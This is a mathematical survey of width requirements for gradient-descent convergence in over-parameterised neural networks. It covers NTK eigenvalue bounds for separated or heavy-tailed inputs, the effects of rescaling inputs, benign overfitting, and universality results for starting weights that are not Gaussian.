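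Halving δ multiplies the first width by 256 and the other two by 16. Zou and Gu's improvement comes from a better lower bound on the gradient and a sharper estimate of how far the weights move. For stochastic gradient descent with batches of b examples, the width they require for deep networks rises to N¹⁷/(b⁴·δ⁸), again omitting the dependence on depth.

*A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports a width smaller than Zou and Gu's by a factor of N⁶L¹¹, where L is the number of layers. This leaves a width of N²L, apart from the dependence on δ. The paper also cites Ji and Telgarsky's result that a width polynomial in log N is enough for two-layer networks when the data are well separated, a much stronger assumption.

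### A bound without the number of inputs

Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar replaced the factor N² with one that depends on the dimension, in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (2024). Their inputs are δ-separated, meaning that no two lie within δ of each other or of each other's negatives. The dimension d can be any number from 3 upwards. W and V both have standard Gaussian entries, and the network divides its output by √m. Let

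λ* = δ²·(1 + d·log(1/δ)/log d)⁻³.

If the width m is at least of order (‖X‖²/λ*)·log(N/p), then with probability at least 1 − p the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK is at least a constant times λ* and at most a constant times the smallest distance between two inputs. λ* is δ²/d³ up to logarithmic factors. For unit inputs ‖X‖² is at most N, so a width of about N·d³/δ² is always enough.

The theorem describes the network only at the start of training and does not prove convergence. But its lower bound also applies to λ_W, so inserting it into the theorem of Du and colleagues gives a width of N⁶·d¹²/δ⁸. For N = 10,000, d = 3 and δ = 0.0001, that is about 5 × 10⁶¹, compared with 10⁷² from the older lower bound, δ/N². The new bound is higher, and therefore better, unless the inputs are so close that δ falls below about d³/N².

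The upper bound comes from the two closest inputs. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the network's output at these inputs, the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK is at most ½‖g₁ − g₂‖², which is on the order of the distance between the inputs when that distance is small.

### The hemisphere transform

The proof of the lower bound first uses the matrix Chernoff inequality to reduce the problem to the average over random weights. Whether a ReLU is active depends only on the direction of its weight vector, so the proof can replace the Gaussian weights with a uniformly random direction u. It can also ignore the inner products xᵢ·xⱼ in the first-layer part of the NTK because, by a theorem of Schur, multiplying by them entry by entry cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue when the inputs have length 1.

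Each input xᵢ gets a weight zᵢ, and the squares of the weights sum to 1. For each direction u, the hemisphere transform T(u) of the weighted points is the sum of the zᵢ over all inputs in the hemisphere around u. The remaining matrix has entries P(u·xᵢ > 0 and u·xⱼ > 0), so its quadratic form at z equals the average of T(u)² over all directions. A small eigenvalue therefore means that, for some choice of weights, the sum is close to zero in almost every hemisphere.

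For example, if two close inputs have weights 1/√2 and −1/√2, T is zero unless the edge of the hemisphere passes between them, which happens with probability θ/π. When it does, T² is ½, so the average of T² is θ/(2π), the value found above for a pair.

To show that no choice of weights cancels too well, Karhadkar and colleagues use spherical harmonics. These functions play the role on the sphere that sines and cosines play on the circle, and those of higher degree vary over shorter distances. The transform multiplies each harmonic of degree r by a fixed number t_r, which shrinks as r grows. Choose J harmonics and let D be the J by N matrix of their values at the inputs. Then

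average of T² ≥ (smallest t_r² among the chosen harmonics)·‖Dz‖².

The classical addition formula gives the entries of DᵀD. The diagonal entries equal J if the choice includes all harmonics of each degree used. The other entries depend only on the angle between two inputs, and they are small by comparison if J is large and the inputs are well separated. For the derivative of the ReLU, the transform removes all even degrees except zero, so the proof uses odd degrees. Harmonics of odd degree take opposite values at x and −x, so the inputs must also stay away from each other's negatives. Once J exceeds δ^(−2(d−2)) times a factor that depends on d, the smallest singular value of D is at least √(J/2).

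Closer inputs therefore require harmonics of higher degree, for which t_r is smaller. Balancing these two effects gives λ*. The same argument applied to the hidden outputs gives δ⁴ instead of δ².

In three dimensions, these facts appear to give a better power of δ than the theorem states. J only needs to be of order 1/δ², so the highest degree is of order 1/δ. Since t_r² falls like r⁻³, the product of t_r² and J/2 is of order δ, which matches the upper bound.

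For deep ReLU networks whose layers do not widen, Karhadkar and colleagues obtain a lower bound that depends on δ⁴, because their proof relies on the outputs of the first hidden layer. Their upper bound is of the order of the number of layers and does not depend on how close the inputs are.

### Uniform inputs in low dimensions

For random inputs, the bounds require an estimate of how close the closest pair is. Two uniform points on the sphere lie within a small distance δ of each other with probability of order δ^(d−1), and there are about N²/2 pairs. The closest pair is therefore typically about N^(−2/(d−1)) apart. The upper bound is proportional to this distance and the lower bound to its square, so the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK lies, up to logarithms, between

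N^(−4/(d−1)) and N^(−2/(d−1)).

The factor 1/d³ disappears because log(1/δ) is about 2·log N/(d − 1), so d·log(1/δ) is of order log N. The table shows the two powers for N = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Dimension d | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.13 |
| 19 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

The logarithms matter at this size. The corollary's full expression for the lower bound is

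(1 + log(N/p)/log d)⁻³·(p²/N⁴)^(1/(d−1)),

times an unspecified constant. With p = 1%, this is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ in dimension 3 and 0.00002 in dimension 10. The corresponding widths, again without constants, are about 10¹⁸ and 800 million.

Both powers stay bounded away from zero exactly when d grows at least as fast as log N. Karhadkar and colleagues conclude that, up to logarithmic factors, this growth is necessary and sufficient for a constant eigenvalue with uniform inputs. This is a much weaker requirement than the one in the sub-Gaussian theorems, where d must grow like a power of N.

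Tail bounds cannot replace this requirement on the dimension, because they limit how far out the inputs lie without keeping them apart. Inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere of radius √d have a sub-Gaussian norm of at most 1.63 in every dimension, yet in three dimensions the smallest eigenvalue falls at least as fast as 1/N, up to constants. More generally, every bounded distribution in a fixed dimension is sub-Gaussian, and its samples get closer together as N grows.

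The starting condition based on s₀ is even harder to meet, because it uses only the hidden outputs. For 10,000 points drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in three dimensions, the median smallest distance between two points is about 0.00024. Then λ is at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, and s₀² is at most about m times that. With LeCun initialisation and inputs of length √3, Polaczyk and Cyranka's condition requires about 7 × 10¹⁴ hidden units instead of 100,000, ignoring constants. The simpler condition, s₀² > 2·‖X‖·‖r₀‖, still requires about 7 × 10¹¹.

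A small eigenvalue slows only one component of the error, so it does not always slow down training. For two near-duplicates, that component is the difference between their errors. If the closest pair above were the whole dataset and only W were trained, this difference would take about 26,000 units of time to fall by a factor of e, while their average error would take about one. The network's initial outputs on the two inputs are almost the same, so the difference starts close to zero if the labels are equal, but is large if they are 1 and −1. Theorems that depend only on the smallest eigenvalue have to hold for the worst labels.

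### Theorems from 2026

Three papers from 2026 also avoid sub-Gaussian assumptions, but their conclusions differ from those above. The first covers the widest range of datasets and networks.

*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) assumes that the N inputs have a bounded joint density on a bounded region. The inputs need not be independent, so the data may come from selection or resampling as long as the joint density exists. The labels are arbitrary. The joint density makes the inputs distinct with probability one, but it does not guarantee a fixed minimum distance between them. The assumption excludes inputs scaled to a fixed length, because a sphere has zero volume, and inputs that take only finitely many values, such as images with integer pixel values.

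The networks can include transformers with normalisation layers, provided that every component is an analytic function, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Wang shows that the NTK has no zero eigenvalue for almost every choice of weights and inputs, mainly by using the fact that an analytic function that is not zero everywhere can vanish only on a set of zero volume. GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, is analytic, but the ReLU itself is not. The conclusion would be false for ReLU networks with biases, because there is a positive probability that the starting weights make all hidden units inactive on every training input.

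Only one block near the output has to be wide. In Wang's examples it needs more than N·d hidden units, where d is the number of outputs, so N = 10,000 and d = 100 would require more than a million. Gradient descent then reaches a region where the gradient is as small as desired, for almost every starting point and all but finitely many sufficiently small step sizes. The theorem also allows an arbitrarily small rescaling of the blocks beforehand. Under standard initialisation and some further scaling assumptions, the permitted step size depends on the depth and on the narrower side of each weight matrix, rather than on the largest width.

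The theorem therefore gives an explicit width but no explicit rate. At each step, the loss falls by a fraction that depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the current NTK. This eigenvalue stays positive but may approach zero, in which case training could stall. Wang also proves that every stationary point outside an exceptional set of zero volume fits the data exactly. This doesn't guarantee zero loss, because training can approach a stationary point in the exceptional set without entering the set.

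Changing the training method can make small eigenvalues less harmful. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, so it takes larger steps in directions where the loss is flat. In *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit*, Riedl, Spiliopoulos and Sirignano (2026) analyse a version that adds a positive multiple of the identity to that matrix before inverting it. The inputs are fixed, bounded and nonzero, and no two are collinear. The network has one hidden layer and a smooth, bounded activation such as tanh. The starting weights need not be Gaussian, but the output weights must be bounded.

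In the infinite-width limit, the network becomes linear in its weights, and a short calculation shows why the method helps. Let a be an eigenvalue of the limiting NTK divided by N, and let γ be the rescaled size of the added multiple. A full Newton step multiplies the corresponding part of the error by

γ/(a + γ).

If a = γ = 10⁻⁸, that part halves at every step. Gradient descent with step size η would multiply it by 1 − ηa, so reducing it by a factor of e would take about 10⁸/η steps. Non-collinear inputs make every a positive, and a small enough γ then makes all parts of the error fall quickly. With γ = 0, one step removes the error in the limit.

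Riedl and colleagues prove an exponential rate only for infinite width. For finite networks, they show that training stays close to the infinite-width limit with high probability for a given number of steps, with explicit rates as the width grows. They do not give a single finite width that guarantees convergence however long training runs. A smaller γ makes training converge faster in the limit but leaves less protection against negative curvature in a finite network, so it presumably requires more width. Each step also requires solving a linear system with m·(d + 2) unknowns.

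The third paper, *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues, 2026), is about prediction on new data rather than zero training loss. In a bilevel problem, an outer objective depends on the solution of an inner one, as in some methods for estimating causal effects. The paper uses ReLU networks with one hidden layer and biases to estimate the two regression functions the problem requires. The inputs are independent and lie in a bounded region. Their density is bounded everywhere and stays above some positive constant on a small ball.

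The bounded density replaces a minimum distance between inputs. If the density never exceeds M, the probability that some two of N inputs lie within δ of each other is at most ½·N²·M·v·δ^d, where v is the volume of the unit ball in d dimensions. For 10,000 uniform points in a cube of volume 1, all pairs are at least 0.00036 apart with probability at least 99%. A bound for separated inputs can therefore apply except in the rare event that two inputs are too close. Opposite inputs cause no problem because the networks have biases. El Khoury and colleagues set the trained networks to zero on a rare event and prove that otherwise the networks remain in the regime where the NTK describes training.

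After T steps on the outer problem, the average squared length of a suitably defined gradient is at most of order 1/T, plus the prediction errors of the two networks and a term for the randomness of small batches. The prediction errors shrink as the sample sizes grow, and whichever shrinks more slowly limits the overall accuracy. The networks must be wide enough to stay in the NTK regime, but gradient flow stops early, so the training loss need not reach zero.

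## Heavy-tailed inputs

The theorems that assume only distinct inputs also apply to heavy-tailed data once every input is rescaled to length 1, but they require very large widths. The much smaller width of N^1.25 requires ‖X‖² to be of order N and s₀² to be of order m. Heavy tails affect these two quantities very differently.

### Degrees of heaviness

Sub-exponential tails, which fall like exp(−u), are the next heavier class after sub-Gaussian ones. Sub-Weibull tails fall like exp(−u^ν) for some ν below 1. All moments are finite in both cases. A power-law tail falls like u^(−α), where α is the tail index, so moments above order α are infinite, including the variance when α is below 2.

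The table compares a million independent entries, the number in N = 10,000 inputs of dimension d = 100. On average, one of the million entries exceeds the level in the last column.

| Tail of one entry | Chance that its size exceeds u | Finite moments | Largest of a million, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | about exp(−u²/2) | All | 4.9 |
| Sub-exponential | exp(−u) | All | 9.8 |
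| Sub-Weibull, ν = ½ | exp(−√u) | All | 39 |
| Power law, α = 2.5 | u^(−2.5) | Below order 2.5 | 112 |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | u^(−1.5) | Below order 1.5 | No standard deviation exists |

For Gaussian entries with variance 1, ‖X‖ is about √N + √d, or 110. With α = 2.5, the largest entry alone is about that large.

### Large entries inflate ‖X‖

The norm ‖X‖ is at least the length of any row or column of X. In the example with α = 2.5, the entries have variance 5, and light-tailed entries with the same variance would give ‖X‖ ≈ 246. The largest entry is about (N·d)^(1/α) = 251. The column that contains it has length about √(63,000 + 50,000), or 336, which makes ‖X‖² nearly twice as large as with light tails. In Polaczyk and Cyranka's starting condition, the required width grows like ‖X‖^1.5, so it rises by a factor of about 1.6 if nothing else changes.

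However, the typical case understates the effect of heavy tails. In one dataset out of a hundred, the largest entry exceeds 1,585. ‖X‖² is then at least 42 times its light-tailed value, and the required width is about 17 times as large. For sub-Gaussian inputs, requiring 99% certainty barely increases the bound on ‖X‖².

*Almost sure convergence of the largest and smallest eigenvalues* (Heiny and Mikosch, 2020) reviews the case where N and d grow in proportion. If α is below 4, ‖X‖² divided by (N·d)^(2/α) tends to a random limit with a Fréchet distribution, which is itself heavy-tailed.

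If d grows more slowly than N, the tails must be heavier to increase the required width. For d = √N, the largest entry outgrows √N only if α is below 3. With α = 2.5, ‖X‖² is of order N^1.2, and the width in Polaczyk and Cyranka's condition rises from N^1.25 to N^1.4. The simpler condition s₀² > 2·‖X‖·‖r₀‖ requires a width of N^1.1 instead of N. Both calculations assume that s₀² remains of order m.

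The initial loss is less sensitive because it depends on the average squared length of the inputs, which stays bounded if the variance is finite. When α is below 2, the variance is infinite and the initial loss can also become very large. With α = 1.5, the squares of the million entries have a sum of order 10⁸ instead of 10⁶, so the squared initial outputs are about 100 times as large.

### Lower bounds do not need light tails

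A huge entry can only increase ‖Xu‖², which is a sum of squares, so it can break an upper bound but not a lower one. Koltchinskii and Mendelson (2013) used this asymmetry in a proof in *Bounding the smallest singular value of a random matrix without concentration*. For a direction u and a threshold τ, ‖Xu‖² is at least τ² times the number of inputs with |⟨xᵢ, u⟩| ≥ τ. This count is a sum of independent zeros and ones, so it stays close to its average however heavy the tails are.

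The proof therefore requires only a small-ball condition, under which the projection of an input onto every direction u exceeds 2τ in absolute value with probability at least Q. Then ‖Xu‖² is at least of order Q·τ²·N. For this bound to hold in all directions at once, N must exceed a constant times d.

For inputs with equal variance in all directions, the small-ball condition holds if the root mean square of every projection is at most a constant times its mean absolute value. For a single entry with α = 2.5, that ratio is 1.34, slightly above the Gaussian's 1.25. Under the small-ball condition, the smallest singular value of X is at least a constant times √N, except with probability exponentially small in N. The proof does not require a bound on the length of individual inputs.

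Heavier tails make the bound less sharp. If α is above 4, the smallest singular value after division by √N is at least 1 minus a term of order √(d/N). For α between 2 and 4, the term is (d/N)^((α−2)/α), up to logarithms, so for α = 2.5 it shrinks only like (d/N)^0.2. *Matrix anti-concentration inequalities with applications (2021)* credits Koltchinskii and Mendelson with pointing out that the largest and smallest singular values play very different roles.

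The limit theorems also require a stronger moment condition for the largest singular value than for the smallest non-zero one. Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Phase transition for the smallest eigenvalue of high-dimensional sample correlation matrices*, recall that ‖X‖²/d has its usual limit almost surely only if the entries have a finite fourth moment. For the smallest non-zero singular value, a theorem of Tikhomirov requires only a finite variance, as long as N/d does not tend to 1.

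### From X to the hidden outputs

The starting condition contains s₀, the smallest singular value of H, not of X. Koltchinskii and Mendelson's result requires more independent rows than columns, but H has fewer rows (inputs) than columns (hidden units). Once the inputs are fixed, however, the hidden units are independent of one another, so the original argument can use them in place of the inputs.

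Their general theorem, which covers arbitrary classes of functions, then appears to give the following. Let h be the list of one hidden unit's outputs on the N inputs, and suppose that |⟨h, z⟩| ≥ 2τ with probability at least Q for every z of length 1. If the inputs have average squared length d and

m ≥ 128·N/(τ²Q²),

then s₀² ≥ mτ²Q/2, except with probability 2·exp(−Q²m/8). Only the average squared length of the inputs enters, so a few very long inputs do no harm. The argument also needs neither truncation nor the factor log N of the matrix Chernoff inequality.

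The difficulty is that Q can be very small. Suppose three inputs of equal length lie in one plane, each at a small angle θ from the next, and z is proportional to (1, −2cos θ, 1). The first and third inputs add up to 2cos θ times the second, so ⟨h, z⟩ is zero whenever the hidden unit is on for all three inputs or off for all three. It is nonzero with probability 2θ/π. When θ is one degree, Q is therefore at most 1.1%, whatever τ is. A useful theorem would have to show that such configurations are rare or harmless, and nobody seems to have published one for H.

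Existing proofs use the asymmetry more simply. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (2023), like Polaczyk and Cyranka, discards the hidden units with very large outputs. But the proof still needs a lower bound on λ, the smallest eigenvalue of the average kernel.

The usual proof of that bound, as in *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, relies on every input having squared length of order d. In the example with α = 2.5, about 420 of the 10,000 inputs contain an entry larger than the typical length of an input, so the proof fails at this step.

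### Rescaling inputs to equal length

An obvious remedy is to rescale every input to length √d. Suppose each input is a random length times a uniformly random direction, as in a multivariate Student distribution, obtained by dividing a Gaussian vector by an independent random number. The rescaled inputs are then uniformly distributed on the sphere of radius √d, with a sub-Gaussian norm of at most 1.63, even if the original length has an infinite mean.

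Rescaling the inputs while keeping their labels changes the function the network has to learn and discards any information in the inputs' lengths. A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(cx) = c·f(x) for positive c, so fitting a label y at an input that is c times too long is equivalent to fitting y/c at the rescaled input.

For independent entries, rescaling repairs ‖X‖. If the entries are symmetric about zero, the rescaled entries are still uncorrelated and have mean square 1. The matrix Chernoff inequality has a version for the largest eigenvalue, which gives

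P(‖X‖² ≥ 2N) ≤ d·(e/4)^(N/d).

For N = 10,000 and d = 100 this is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for every tail index, including those below 2. Heiny and Mikosch simulated a case with fewer inputs than dimensions, equivalent to 1,000 inputs of dimension 10,000. The entries had a Student distribution with 2.1 degrees of freedom (so α = 2.1), scaled to variance 1. The value of ‖X‖²/d was 35.3 before rescaling and 1.73 afterwards, the same as for Gaussian entries. Their theorem for this limit requires a moment condition that is hard to check, and their only worked example with an infinite fourth moment has α exactly equal to 4.

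Rescaling does not restore the sub-Gaussian assumption itself. With α = 2.5 and d = 10,000, the first entry has about a one-in-a-million chance of being at least as large as the typical length of the whole input. When this happens, the entry is typically still above √(d/2), or about 71, after rescaling. The sub-Gaussian norm must therefore be at least 18, and the same calculation gives a lower bound of order √(d/log d) for every finite α.

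When α < 2, dominant coordinates are no longer rare. Each coordinate contributes a share of the input's squared length. Heiny and Mikosch quote a result that the expected sum of the squares of these shares tends to 1 − α/2 as d grows, whereas equal shares would give 1/d. The largest share is at least the sum of the squared shares, so with α = 1.5 one coordinate holds on average at least about a quarter of the squared length, even when d is large.

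### Nearly parallel inputs

Dominant coordinates are a problem when two inputs share one. If both inputs have an entry much larger than √d in the same coordinate, they are almost parallel, and rescaling makes them almost equal, or almost opposite if the entries differ in sign. Lin and colleagues count the pairs of inputs whose entries both exceed √d in the same coordinate. The expected number of such pairs is about ½·N²·d·P², where P is the probability that one entry exceeds √d. For a power law, P is of order d^(−α/2), so the expected number is of order N²·d^(1−α), which becomes d^(3−α) when N and d grow in proportion.

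This explains why their theorem has a threshold at α = 3. With fewer inputs than dimensions, the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ/d after rescaling tends to (1 − √(N/d))² if α is above 3, and to zero if α is between 2 and 3. At α = 3 the limit can be random, because the number of damaging pairs follows a Poisson distribution. A pair whose cosine γ exceeds √(N/d) produces an eigenvalue near (1 − γ)(1 − N/(dγ)). For N/d = 0.1 and γ = 0.8, this eigenvalue is near 0.175, compared with a smallest eigenvalue of 0.47 without such a pair.

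Heiny and Mikosch's simulation at α = 2.1 gave a result that seems to contradict this: the smallest eigenvalue after rescaling was 0.469, almost exactly the Gaussian value. But a single run could easily miss the effect, because a rough count for that size gives fewer than one pair with a common dominant coordinate.

With more inputs than dimensions, Lin and colleagues need only a finite variance for their result on the smallest non-zero singular value of the rescaled X. This result doesn't prevent s₀ from being small, because that singular value measures how close the columns of X are to being linearly dependent, whereas s₀ becomes small as soon as two rows of H nearly coincide. The count N²·d^(1−α) still applies, and for N = d² it grows with d for every α below 5.

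How much this matters depends on N, d and α. For N = 10,000 and d = 100, the closest two rescaled inputs are about 20 degrees apart if α = 2.5, compared with about 59 degrees for uniform inputs. A pair 20 degrees apart limits λ to at most about 0.03, which is weaker than the limit of 0.023 already set by the low dimension. If α = 1.5, a rough calculation puts the closest pair about 2 degrees apart, which limits λ to at most about 0.0004.

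Without rescaling, such pairs are harmless. For two inputs of length ℓ at a small angle θ, the smallest eigenvalue of the average kernel is about (ℓ²/d)·θ²/4. The angle is small only because ℓ is large, and the two effects cancel. Rescaling an input with one dominant entry shrinks its ordinary coordinates, which distinguish it from another such input. So for independent entries, rescaling removes a large ‖X‖ but can make s₀ small.

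The table summarises this for symmetric independent entries, with N smaller than d and both growing in proportion.

| Tails | ‖X‖² as drawn | ‖X‖² after rescaling | Inputs after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-exponential or sub-Weibull | N | N | Stay apart |
| α between 3 and 4 | N^(4/α) | N, up to logarithms | Stay apart |
| α between 2 and 3 | N^(4/α) | N, up to logarithms | Some become nearly parallel |
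| α below 2 | N^(4/α) | N, up to logarithms | Many become nearly parallel |

### Classifiers that fit noisy labels

More is known about heavy-tailed inputs in the study of benign overfitting, where a model fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and still predicts almost as well as the noise allows. These results concern prediction on new data, and those for heavy-tailed inputs cover linear models.

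Okudo and Kobayashi (2024), in *Benign Overfitting under Learning Rate Conditions for α Sub-exponential Inputs*, consider two classes centred at μ and −μ, with independent noise in each coordinate (up to a rotation) and a fraction of wrong labels. Their α is the exponent called ν above, so their noise is at worst sub-Weibull and has all its moments. They train a linear classifier by gradient descent on the logistic loss. If d is at least of order N² and N·‖μ‖², up to logarithms, the error on new data exceeds the noise rate by at most

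exp(−c·(‖μ‖²/√d)^ν).

If ‖μ‖²/√d is 100, the exponent is 10,000c for sub-Gaussian noise, 100c for sub-exponential noise and 10c for ν = ½. Heavier tails therefore require a stronger signal, but the error still tends to the noise rate.

Okudo and Kobayashi also conclude that heavier tails require a smaller learning rate. When N grows along with d, their sufficient rate is of order d^(−2/ν). For d = 10,000, this is 10⁻⁴ with sub-Gaussian noise (ν = 2) and 10⁻¹⁶ with ν = ½. The drop probably comes from the proof, where the rate depends on an upper bound for ‖X‖ that worsens quickly as ν falls. If X has independent entries with bounded fourth moments and d exceeds N, then ‖X‖² is of order d, so a rate of order 1/d should be enough for every ν.

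The simulations used 200 training examples, with noise at ν = 0.25, 0.5 or 2 and 5% of the labels wrong. As the dimension rose from 100 to 1,500, training error stayed near zero and test error settled near 5%. The theorem would require a dimension of at least order N², which is 40,000 for N = 200.

Shang (2021), in *Benign overfitting without concentration*, studies linear regression and replaces the assumption of sub-Gaussian inputs with a small-ball assumption. The predictor is the shortest weight vector that fits all the data. The sufficient condition for benign overfitting involves the effective rank of the inputs' covariance matrix, which is large when the variance is spread over many directions. The label noise must still be sub-Gaussian. The small-ball assumption gives the lower bound on the singular values, but the proof also needs an upper bound on a sum of squares, which Shang calls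 "non-trivial" to obtain for heavy-tailed inputs.

Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025) allow power-law tails in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*. Their noise vectors have independent coordinates with slightly more than two finite moments, and may then be multiplied by a fixed matrix and a random scalar. They show that it is enough for the noise vectors to be nearly orthogonal. The vectors need not have equal lengths, because many expressions in the proof do not change when a vector is rescaled.

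The price is a very high dimension. For equal variance in all directions, a constant random length and r finite moments, with r between 2 and 4, their sufficient condition for noisy labels is that d be at least of order N raised to the larger of

(4 + r)/(2(r − 2)) and 1 + 8/r.

This is N³ for r = 4, N⁸ for r = 2.4 and about N³⁰ for r = 2.1.

Hashimoto and colleagues ran simulations with d = N^1.8, a signal of length N^0.3 and Student-distributed noise. As N grew, test error fell towards the noise rate when the noise had finite moments up to order 2.1, 2.4 or 3, but not when it had finite moments only up to order 1.8 or 1.9. They take this as a sign that finite variance is necessary, but leave the proof as an open problem. The runs in which test error fell towards the noise rate lie far outside the range of dimensions that the theorem covers. All the runs used the same growth rate for the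 signal, so they do not show whether a stronger signal would also bring test error down when the variance is infinite.

### Neural networks

The corresponding results for networks still assume light tails. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) allows any sub-Gaussian noise in the data. Its "long-tailed" data are atypical examples, not inputs with heavy-tailed entries. Hashimoto and colleagues mention an earlier result for shallow networks that makes a stronger assumption than sub-Gaussian inputs.

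Two other papers allow heavy tails but do not cover training a neural network by gradient descent. *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) bounds the statistical error of deep networks that minimise a loss on heavy-tailed data, but these bounds do not show whether gradient descent finds the minimiser. In *Convergence Rates of Stochastic Gradient Descent under Infinite Noise Variance*, Wang, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2021) analyse the training algorithm and apply their results to linear regression and generalised linear models with heavy-tailed data. However, they assume a strongly convex loss, which a neural network does not have.

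*Can Adaptive Gradient Methods Converge under Heavy-Tailed Noise?* (2026) drops the assumption of convexity and studies AdaGrad, which adapts its step sizes to past gradients. In this paper, the random error in each gradient is heavy-tailed. Heavy-tailed inputs can cause such errors if every step uses fresh data. On a fixed training set, however, the error from picking a random batch takes only finitely many values for any given weights, so all its moments are finite.

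We found no convergence theorem that derives a network's width from a heavy-tailed input distribution. In principle, the results for arbitrary distinct inputs still apply. If the entries have a density, then with probability one no two inputs are parallel, and the 2018 theorem of Du and colleagues applies after rescaling. But that theorem requires a width of order N⁶/λ_W⁴, where λ_W is the smallest eigenvalue of the expected first-layer part of the NTK. In the example with α = 1.5, where the closest pair of inputs is about 2 degrees apart, λ_W is at most about 0.007, so the required width exceeds 10³².

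## Light-tailed starting weights that are not Gaussian

Changing the distribution of the starting weights usually affects the theory much less than allowing heavy-tailed inputs does, as long as the weights' tails stay light. This matters in practice because PyTorch draws starting weights from a uniform distribution by default, as Jin and Montúfar (2020) mention in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*. Uniform weights between −√(3/d) and √(3/d) and random signs divided by √d both have variance 1/d, as in LeCun initialisation.

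### Why the distribution disappears in later layers

The output of a network with one hidden layer is a sum of m terms Vⱼhⱼ, where hⱼ is the output of hidden unit j and Vⱼ is its output weight. If m is large and no term dominates, the central limit theorem makes this sum approximately normal, and its approximate distribution depends on the distribution of V's entries only through their mean and variance.

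Lindeberg's replacement method bounds the error. It replaces the entries of V one at a time with Gaussian entries of the same mean and variance, and tracks the average of a smooth function of the output. In a Taylor expansion, each replacement leaves the averages of the first- and second-order terms unchanged. The third-order term is of order m^(−3/2), because Vⱼ is of order 1/√m. So m replacements change the average by at most order 1/√m, which is 1% for 10,000 units, ignoring constants. For symmetric distributions, the third-order terms also average to zero, and the error falls to order 1/m.

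Deep networks are harder, because a change in an early layer affects every unit of the next one. In *Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito (2026) calculate that the direct argument works only if each layer is much wider than the sixth power of the next layer's width. They avoid this requirement by replacing the weights with Gaussian ones layer by layer, starting at the output. Once the later layers have Gaussian weights, averaging over those weights makes the output depend only weakly on any single earlier unit.

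### How close the outputs are to Gaussian

Balasubramanian and Ross (2026), in *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks*, allow any Lipschitz activation, including the ReLU. The weights must be independent with mean zero, and the rows of each weight matrix must have the same distribution. After rescaling to a fixed variance, the weights of the last layer need three finite moments, and those of earlier layers need 2p moments for some p above 2. For a fixed set of inputs, a network with ℓ hidden layers of widths m₁ to m_ℓ and k outputs is then within

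C·k^(1/3)·Σⱼ mⱼ^(−q^(ℓ−j)/6), where q = (p − 2)/(3(2p − 1)),

of its Gaussian limit. The distance here is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the least average distance by which one has to move the network's outputs to give them the limiting distribution.

If all moments are finite, q can be arbitrarily close to 1/6. With one hidden layer, the bound falls like m^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many units. With two hidden layers, it falls roughly like m^(−1/36), so halving it takes about 69 billion times as many. Much of the slowness comes from the proof, which first compares averages of smooth functions and then loses a factor in the exponent at every layer when it converts the result. Balasubramanian and Ross suggest that the optimal rate is presumably m^(−1/2), though it may require further assumptions. Their bound holds even if the limiting covariance matrix is singular.

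In *Wide neural networks with general weights*, Celli (2026) obtains m^(−1/2) but requires many more moments. The table compares the two results with a corollary of Giovagnini and colleagues, for hidden layers of equal width m.

| | Balasubramanian and Ross | Celli | Giovagnini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite moments | More than 4, and 3 in the last layer | 20 for one hidden layer, 80 for three | 3, with a Gaussian first layer |
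| Activation | Lipschitz | Lipschitz | Bounded, with three bounded derivatives |
| Gaussian biases | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Rate, one hidden layer | m^(−1/6) | m^(−1/2) | m^(−1/2) |
| Rate, three hidden layers | about m^(−1/216), if all moments are finite | m^(−1/2) | m^(−1/2) |

Celli's rates in the table are for a single input. For several inputs, the theorem gives the same rate in a different distance, but requires extra conditions and twice as many moments. Giovagnini and colleagues also bound the Wasserstein-2 distance, which penalises large deviations more. Their introduction gives the rate for that distance as about m^(−1/4), but for two or more hidden layers the theorems as printed give m^(−1/8).

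Uniform and ±1 weights have finite moments of every order, so they satisfy the moment conditions. But Celli's constants, which are explicit, exceed 10²³ for one hidden layer, even without a factor that depends on the input. If that factor is of order 1, the bound is vacuous until the network has about 10⁴⁶ hidden units. These theorems therefore support the claim that the distribution stops mattering, but they can't be used to predict the width at which this happens.

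The same limit holds for other architectures. *Gaussian equivalence for CNN with non-Gaussian weights* (2026) proves it for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image. The proof assumes that the weights are independent, with mean zero and sufficiently many finite moments. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) studies training with adaptive step sizes at infinite width and has a separate setting for non-Gaussian weights.

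### The first layer is different

A unit in the first hidden layer sums only d terms, however wide the network is. Balasubramanian and Ross therefore keep the actual distribution of the first layer in their limit, and the covariance in Celli's limit also starts from that distribution. Giovagnini and colleagues assume Gaussian first-layer weights for the same reason. Biases raise the same issue because each unit has only one, so there is nothing to average.

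For inputs with many non-zero coordinates of similar size, the central limit theorem also applies to w·x. *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (2017) uses this to approximate the ReLU kernel for high-dimensional inputs. A follow-up, *Exchangeability and Kernel Invariance in Trained MLPs* (2018), notes that the argument does not extend to trained networks, whose weights are no longer independent.

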